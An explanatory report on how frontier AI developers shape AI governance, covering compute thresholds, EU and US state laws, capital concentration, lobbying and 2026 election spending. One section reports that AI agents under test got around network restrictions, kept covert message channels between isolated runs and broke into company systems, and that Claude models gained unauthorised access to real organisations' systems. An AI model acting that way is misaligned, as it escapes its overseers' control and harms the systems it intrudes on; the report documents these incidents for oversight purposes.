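# The power of frontier AI developers over AI governance, and the rules they must follow

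## Which companies are frontier AI developers, and who else governs AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and software, answer questions in most fields, and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. AI governance means the laws, standards, contracts, company policies and pledges that steer how people build and use AI. Frontier developers have to follow these rules, but they also write quite a few of them, including their own policies on testing and release.

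### The companies that train frontier models

There is no official register of frontier developers. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, each from a different company. Five of the companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese. By late July, OpenAI and Meta had released newer models, and a new version of xAI's Grok had come out under the company name SpaceXAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The set of companies changes more slowly than the set of models, but its boundary is unclear. Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China also train large general-purpose models, as do Amazon and Microsoft in the United States, and whether any of them belongs at the frontier can change from month to month.

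Few companies become frontier AI developers because frontier systems are expensive to build. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms produce them.

Frontier AI developers differ from other companies in the industry because they train the models. Chip makers such as Nvidia design the processors, cloud companies rent out data centres full of them, and thousands of other firms pay to use finished models in their own products or offices. None of these businesses decides what a model learns or which safeguards it has. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power and trains the Gemini models.

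The frontier AI laws of California and New York put duties only on model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### What counts as AI governance

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* divides the field into three levels: company, national and international. The instruments are quite different from one another:

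- California's SB 53, which obliges developers of frontier models to publish safety information, is a law.
- ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international document on how an organisation should manage its AI, is a standard. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a customer insists.
- A clause that forbids customers to develop weapons with a model is a contract term. Developers usually put such clauses in an "acceptable use policy".
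- A safety framework is a company policy. In it a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them.
- The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies signed, are a voluntary pledge.

In practice, company policies, standards and laws overlap. SB 53 requires the larger developers to write a safety framework and comply with it, which gives a company policy legal force. The framework must also describe how the developer uses national and international standards. In Europe, a developer must give its acceptable use policy to companies that build on its model.

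Government bodies and advocacy groups also help govern AI. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU. In the United States, state officials do much of the work. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. Advocacy groups have no formal power, but they publish grades. In summer 2026, seven experts convened by the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also soon have their own body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes their plan for a standards organisation without government oversight.

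### How lawmakers decide which models count

A law on frontier models needs a test for what a frontier model is. Most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a large language model there is a rule of thumb, which the Commission adopts in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

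training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, often a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some parameters at a time, the rule should use the number of active parameters.

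Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Another method in the Commission's guidelines is to multiply the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. By that method, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take about six weeks to train this model.

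| Training compute | Jurisdiction | Legal effect | Does the example model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | EU | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Yes |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | EU | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | Yes |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | Frontier model | No |

The EU's legal term for the most capable models is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The example model is well above the threshold for this category. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 83 trillion tokens.

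California adds a test of company size. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply to this group. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore be a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

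### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and it is a rough guide to what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has more computing power to use while answering, but a training compute threshold doesn't count that computing power. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

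Regulators must also decide which computing power counts toward a threshold. When a developer generates private synthetic data for training, the Commission counts the computing power used to generate it, even for samples the developer discarded. It doesn't count the computing power used to train a "parent" model from which a smaller model learns. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a large one and still have a modest official figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that states will count computing power differently, and that companies will have a reason to keep models just under the threshold.

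Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10^26. The projection for 2030 is 239 models above 10^26 FLOP, and they are unlikely to all be at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should target large companies, identified for example by their research spending, rather than individual models. California's revenue test is a small step in that direction. But they concede that nobody has found a better technical proxy than compute. Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it, and a developer above it can try to show that its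 model is not among the most advanced.

### The life of one model

Suppose a company decides to build the 200-billion-parameter model and sell it in Europe and the United States.

During planning, a company's managers make nearly all the decisions, including how many chips to reserve, which data to collect, and what the model should be good at. The Commission expects the company to estimate training compute at this stage, accurate to within 30%. Once the company knows that training will take more than 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

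The developer then trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (pre-training), and trains it further to shape its behaviour (post-training). Chip makers and cloud companies supply the computing hardware. The Commission considers the model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and treats anything the developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model.

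Testing overlaps with training. The developer's staff, sometimes with help from outside evaluators, check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to CSIS.

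A developer's staff may use a model before any customer sees it, often to write software or to help build its successor. Outsiders see very little of this internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that EU law may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

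The developer ordinarily decides whether and how to release a model. It chooses who gets access, at what price, and whether customers use the model over the internet or can download its weights (the trained parameters). Governments sometimes intervene. Hiscott and colleagues recount that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026.

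EU law has a name for each company's role. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Here the provider is the developer, wherever its headquarters are. A downstream provider builds its own AI product, such as a legal research tool, on another company's model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose AI cameras read customers' emotions. The shop is the deployer and has to put up a notice. A firm that fine-tunes a model rarely becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model.

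Monitoring continues while people use the model. The developer watches for misuse and reports serious incidents to the authorities. In the EU, downstream providers and members of the public can complain to the AI Office. Developers eventually replace most models with newer ones. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to make a provider take a model off the market, as 高 notes. Withdrawal does little if the weights are public, because copies remain on other people's computers.

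### From pledges to binding law

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, when the EU had almost finished its AI Act. California's first attempt at a binding law, SB 1047, failed that September, and the state laws that followed required less. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting had to become mandatory because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. According to CSIS, the strictest bills failed across the states, and those that became law were modest ones that mirror what the industry already does.

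These are the main laws now in place, with one EU document that goes with them:

- The EU AI Act dates from 2024; its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) records.
- The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document of 2025, describes steps a developer can take to show that it meets those rules.
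- SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026.
- The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, became law in December 2025 and takes effect, with amendments of March 2026, on 1 January 2027.
- SB 315, Illinois's law of 2026, adds independent audits of developers' safety practices.
- China's Interim Measures for generative AI have covered services offered to the public since 15 August 2023.
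- South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

The United States has no federal equivalent. In September 2026, senators were still negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

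## Why do these companies hold so much power over how AI is governed?

Without a federal law, developers' own policies still settle many questions in the United States that a regulator would settle in aviation or medicine. But the case for counting frontier developers among the strongest forces in AI governance doesn't rest only on that gap. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers make the choices that matter most: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it.
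2. Developers hold most of the evidence that a regulator would need to judge those choices.
3. The talent, capital and computing power for frontier AI are in few hands.
4. Governments depend on the developers' products and technical knowledge.
5. Therefore, developers have a large say in how AI is governed, even where the law gives them no formal role.

AI developers would hold unusual power over governance because they decide what to build, know things that officials don't, have few rivals who might choose differently, and sell to the governments that supervise them. No single one of these premises is enough. Car makers, for example, decide what cars to build, but nobody concludes that they govern the roads.

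In *Business Power in Global Governance* (2007), the political scientist Doris Fuchs distinguishes three kinds of business power. Instrumental power is direct influence on decision-makers, for example through lobbying or election money. Discursive power is the ability to shape how people think about a problem and which solutions they find reasonable. Structural power comes from a company's position in the economy. For example, a government may drop a planned tax because it expects firms to move abroad, even if no firm has asked it to. Fuchs also counts as structural the power that companies gain when they write and apply rules themselves. The four premises are mostly about structural power, which a developer would have even if it never lobbied.

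### Who makes the choices

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that power over AI is shifting from public to private hands. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is reviewing Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, and criticizes Maas for discussing what "we" should do without asking who has the power to do it. In Chesterman's account, states can still regulate markets, control strategic supplies such as chips, and impose costs on companies, but private firms decide what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. A few firms in a few countries control the "chokepoints" of frontier AI: computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment.

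Chesterman's main example is the Global Digital Compact, which the UN's member states adopted in 2024. The states committed to making their digital laws comply with international human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. This is decent evidence that international law is hard to apply to companies, but the same is true of oil and clothing companies. It doesn't establish that AI developers are stronger than states, and Chesterman doesn't claim that they are.

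The companies' own conduct is better evidence of their power. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that the model had reached it, and decided what should follow. Anthropic is in a similar position. In November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic AI-driven progress, a threshold in its safety framework (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

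Control of a company may rest with very few people. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives a company formed by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Chesterman writes that "a handful of men" control the chokepoints. "Handful" seems fair, but one of the seven co-founders is a woman, Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board.

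The premise that these companies hold so much power is weakest for decisions about release. OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-5.6 in 2026 at the US government's request, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the export order of June 2026 are other cases of officials intervening. The premise looks solid for decisions about design, speed and safeguards.

### Who holds the evidence

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes security breaches by AI agents that OpenAI was putting through training and cybersecurity tests on its own systems. It draws on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions, passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI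 wiped the message board the agents had been using, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No regulator could have run that audit, and outsiders again learned of the problem because the company looked and chose to tell them. Outside evaluators see some internal material, but they can't always publish it. METR, an independent evaluator, issued a public report without most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic kept that evidence out. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, at most laboratories an outsider who disagrees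 with a decision can warn or publish but can't stop anything.

OpenAI had the evidence for weeks without understanding it. Holding the records gives a company an advantage over regulators, but a smaller one than if it always understood them.

The law can also force companies to disclose information. US securities law required Anthropic to publish its revenue, voting structure and main contracts because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances still comes from leaked documents. But securities law leaves gaps. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. They counted eighteen business relationships and found only four in which both companies named each other. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet services company, but doesn't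 mention Akamai in the prospectus.

Frontier AI developers now hold a lot of power over how AI is governed, but this has more to do with current disclosure law than with anything special about AI. Legislators could change this if they knew what information to ask for.

### How concentrated are money, computing power and talent?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and first-day trading briefly pushed its value above $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offering surpassed the one made in June by SpaceX, which also owns a frontier developer.

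OpenAI isn't publicly listed yet, so its figures come from the press. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports its 2025 spending and the valuation it was seeking in June. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives its latest revenue, and *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives its number of users.

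| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price (November 2026) | $1 trillion (target, June 2026) |
| Revenue | $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion a year, at the pace of November 2026 |
| Customers or users | More than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in a year | 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay |
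| Spending | $895.4 billion in signed commitments, nearly all for computing | $34 billion in 2025, against $13 billion of revenue |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, but the cost of entry is better evidence of concentration than size is, since even a trillion-dollar company could have many competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Anthropic's commitments help explain why there aren't more. They total about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, to be paid over roughly two decades. No university could sign contracts of that size, and few governments would want to.

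Talent is harder to measure, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal, but people seem to move between the same few employers. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI.

The premise holds most clearly for capital. It also holds for computing power, although many of the companies that control it are cloud companies and chip makers rather than developers.

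### What governments need from developers

Governments depend on developers for access to their models. The US testing body, CAISI, examines unreleased models because developers have agreed to let it. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarks were classified. Governments are also customers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms on which the military could use Claude.

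AI companies also hold power because their performance affects the economy. In early December 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was running about 20% below its internal target for the quarter, and AI shares fell around the world, according to 凤凰网. An official who has watched that happen has a reason to go easy on the industry even without being lobbied, and this is structural power in Fuchs's sense.

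The premise that governments hold back from regulating AI developers because they depend on them also has the least direct evidence. An official who drops a rule for fear of a market crash is unlikely to write that down, so researchers can rarely tell this kind of restraint apart from honest doubt about the rule. Developers also depend on governments for building permits, export licences, courts and contracts, and a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can often turn to another.

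### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the general public. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

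The choice of participants also affected people outside the list, since a hospital whose software supplier had access could hope for faster repairs than one whose supplier didn't. Yet no law specified whom Anthropic had to include. Some of the partners also had close business ties to it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". These companies run a large share of the world's computing infrastructure, so a regulator would probably have included them too, and their inclusion needn't mean favouritism.

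Anthropic wrote a rule about who could use a dangerous capability, and could enforce it because it controlled the model. This is the kind of rule-setting by companies that Fuchs describes. Anthropic's caution is hard to fault, since selling the model to everyone would have given it to attackers as well as defenders, and no public body had the job of choosing who got it. But another developer, or Anthropic in a worse year, might write a looser rule.

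The release also drew in the government. Chesterman observed in mid-2026 that worries about cybersecurity after Mythos Preview were beginning to change official attitudes, and cybersecurity concerns prompted the administration's voluntary scheme for scrutinising models before release. Glasswing therefore only partly supports the argument, because Anthropic acted first and alone, but within months its action had given officials a reason to get involved.

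### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two advances in breaking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could discuss both openly.

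Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, then separately found a more serious problem, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

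On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. They confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings, and wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The companies named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Bitcoin transaction signatures, for example, rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and bitcoin owners couldn't tell from the statement whether that mathematics was among the weak kinds.

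This case is weaker evidence than it looks that private firms control what the public learns. The companies wrote that they had been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government, which leaves open who had the final say, and the government spoke first. Keeping the details of a flaw quiet until people can protect themselves is also normal practice in computer security, and officials might well have done the same.

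The case is much stronger evidence for the premises about knowledge and dependence. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the US government learned of a weakness in the internet's cryptography because they reported it. The two companies know what they found, and they have moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other people whose data is at risk have to decide how urgently to act based only on a short statement and the NSA's advice.

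### Chip makers and cloud companies

Developers need a lot of other companies' hardware. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110.0 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion. Buying at short notice is expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, and gave $5.0 billion of short-term computing as one of the two main reasons.

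Anthropic's suppliers also help to finance and sell its models. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which bill the customers and take a fee. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, which pay for chip rent, carry 9% interest, according to contracts attached to the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). In principle, a supplier with this kind of leverage could make demands about which models Anthropic builds and when it sells them.

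The suppliers' hold on Anthropic has limits. Before the listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, but in shares that generally carry no votes. Anthropic also spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory would have. The suppliers are also counting on Anthropic's payments.

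Developers' dependence on cloud companies counts against the view that they govern AI independently. But most of the power they lack here belongs to other large companies, and one of those, Google, is a frontier developer itself. This dependence should therefore do little to reassure anyone who worries that private firms have too much control over AI.

Governments still have some leverage over the chips and data centres that developers need. Chesterman's best example of continuing state power is US export controls on advanced chips, which restrict who can build frontier models. Local politics also matters, since opposition to data centres has been growing across the United States. The Morningstar analyst distinguishes between capacity that a developer has under contract and capacity that has power and permits.

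### Investors and staff

Investors limit managers' choices, mostly by making it harder to slow down. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure before a planned stock market listing in 2027. The measure, "time-discounted revenue", gives less weight to money that arrives later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). Brockman also wrote that most projects should look ahead about six months. A manager under those instructions has less freedom to delay a product for extra testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the whole industry, arguing that investors have bet on speed and won't let the companies slow down.

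Anthropic has tried to protect itself from such pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects against shareholders' profits. Outside shareholders also can't outvote the founders. But the company still has to pay for $895 billion of commitments.

Researchers could be a stronger check, because they are scarce and hard to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Staff can therefore overturn a board's decision, but it's less clear that they can slow a company down. Coxon left Anthropic in protest. Evan Hubinger, who leads its stress tests of alignment (whether a model's goals match what its developers intended), stayed. He publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade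 above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But Rosenbacke and colleagues mention no release that either researcher stopped.

Investors and staff both weaken the claim that executives can do as they please. They do much less to move control towards the public.

### Competition

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders also said that none of them could slow down alone. A company that pauses may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, because its rivals carry on.

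If this is right, the premise about choices should say that developers decide how fast AI advances as a group, and that no single developer controls the pace. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus the same way. In his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but treats the rest of the slowdown as something the whole industry must do together or not at all. Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to rivals without this.

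The objection is a little weaker than it looks, because "we can't stop because the others won't" is a convenient thing for a company to believe, and developers have had some freedom in particular decisions. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, and its revenue still grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Other products presumably brought in most of that, so the growth doesn't prove that holding the model back cost Anthropic nothing. But a company that can forgo sales of its strongest model and still more than double its revenue has some choice about safeguards, though it may have much less choice about the overall pace of development.

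Because the companies compete, only a government, another outside authority or an enforceable agreement could slow them all at once.

### Open-weight models

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, let people download their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run such a model, remove its safeguards, or train it further for a purpose the developer would have refused. The developer loses most of its control over safeguards once it releases the weights, because it can't choose the model's users the way Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and it can't take the model back.

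Publishing a model's weights spreads control over its use much more than control over its development. A company still chooses what to train and whether to publish it, and few companies can pay for training at the frontier. Open models have also tended to trail the best closed ones, so a closed developer is usually the only one with a new capability for some time, and it decides who gets access.

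Open weights and rival laboratories limit how long that period lasts. Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to expect much of a head start in cryptography. In their joint statement, they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and said they were strengthening their safeguards to keep their own models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

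## How do developers influence the rules written for them?

Frontier developers would have power over AI governance even without contact with politicians, but they also try to influence them directly and often. They hire lobbyists, fund candidates, send lawmakers suggested wording for laws and meet heads of government. Some of this is useful, since legislators need advice from people who have trained models. The worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

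Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande looked into this in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were exerting influence, and how. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They named these channels most often:

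| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers, for example through funding) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (officials defer to people they admire) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

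The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. The sample of seventeen people is also small, and in 2024 the United States had hardly any binding AI law for companies to capture. Since then, several statutes have passed and an election has been held, so it's now possible to compare what companies asked for with what they got.

### Lobbying in Washington

US companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying every quarter. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, gives these totals for the first half of 2026:

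| Company | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, Anthropic or the chip maker Nvidia. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The other three companies together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

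These sums are small for such large companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 0.02% of its revenue on lobbying. It could easily spend far more, so the totals are a poor measure of influence, but their growth shows that the companies think Washington matters more than it used to.

The filings also list the topics a company lobbied on, but not the positions it took. In the second quarter Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other things, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company that wanted stricter safety standards and one that wanted none would both report "AI safety standards". A lot of the money in the 2026 elections came from Anthropic and went to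 a group that wants more regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was overstating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The 2026 midterms

Most AI election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Three sets of them mattered. The table draws on Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026), and The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers*.

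| Network | Main backers | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | About $100 million at launch, just over $20 million left after the election |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | $40 million from Anthropic to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action |
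| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians who favour the tech industry | $65 million from Meta |

Anthropic stipulated that a nonprofit it funded couldn't spend the donation on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC in one reporting period (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), though that money may have come from other donors. But a restricted gift can free up unrestricted money for campaigns, so the condition limits election spending less than it seems to.

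The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was a candidate. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other estimates of the total run from $21.3 million to more than $29 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same bill. In a victory speech quoted by Fortune (2026), Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

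Both networks otherwise did well in the primaries. According to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, by July 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and one had lost, while Public First Action had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. But a committee can get a record like this by backing people who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

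The results in November were poor. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost too. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

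Meta's committees worked at state level and backed candidates from both parties. CIO Dive reports that Meta cited the growing number of restrictive state AI bills as a reason for starting one of the committees. It is unclear how many seats this money changed.

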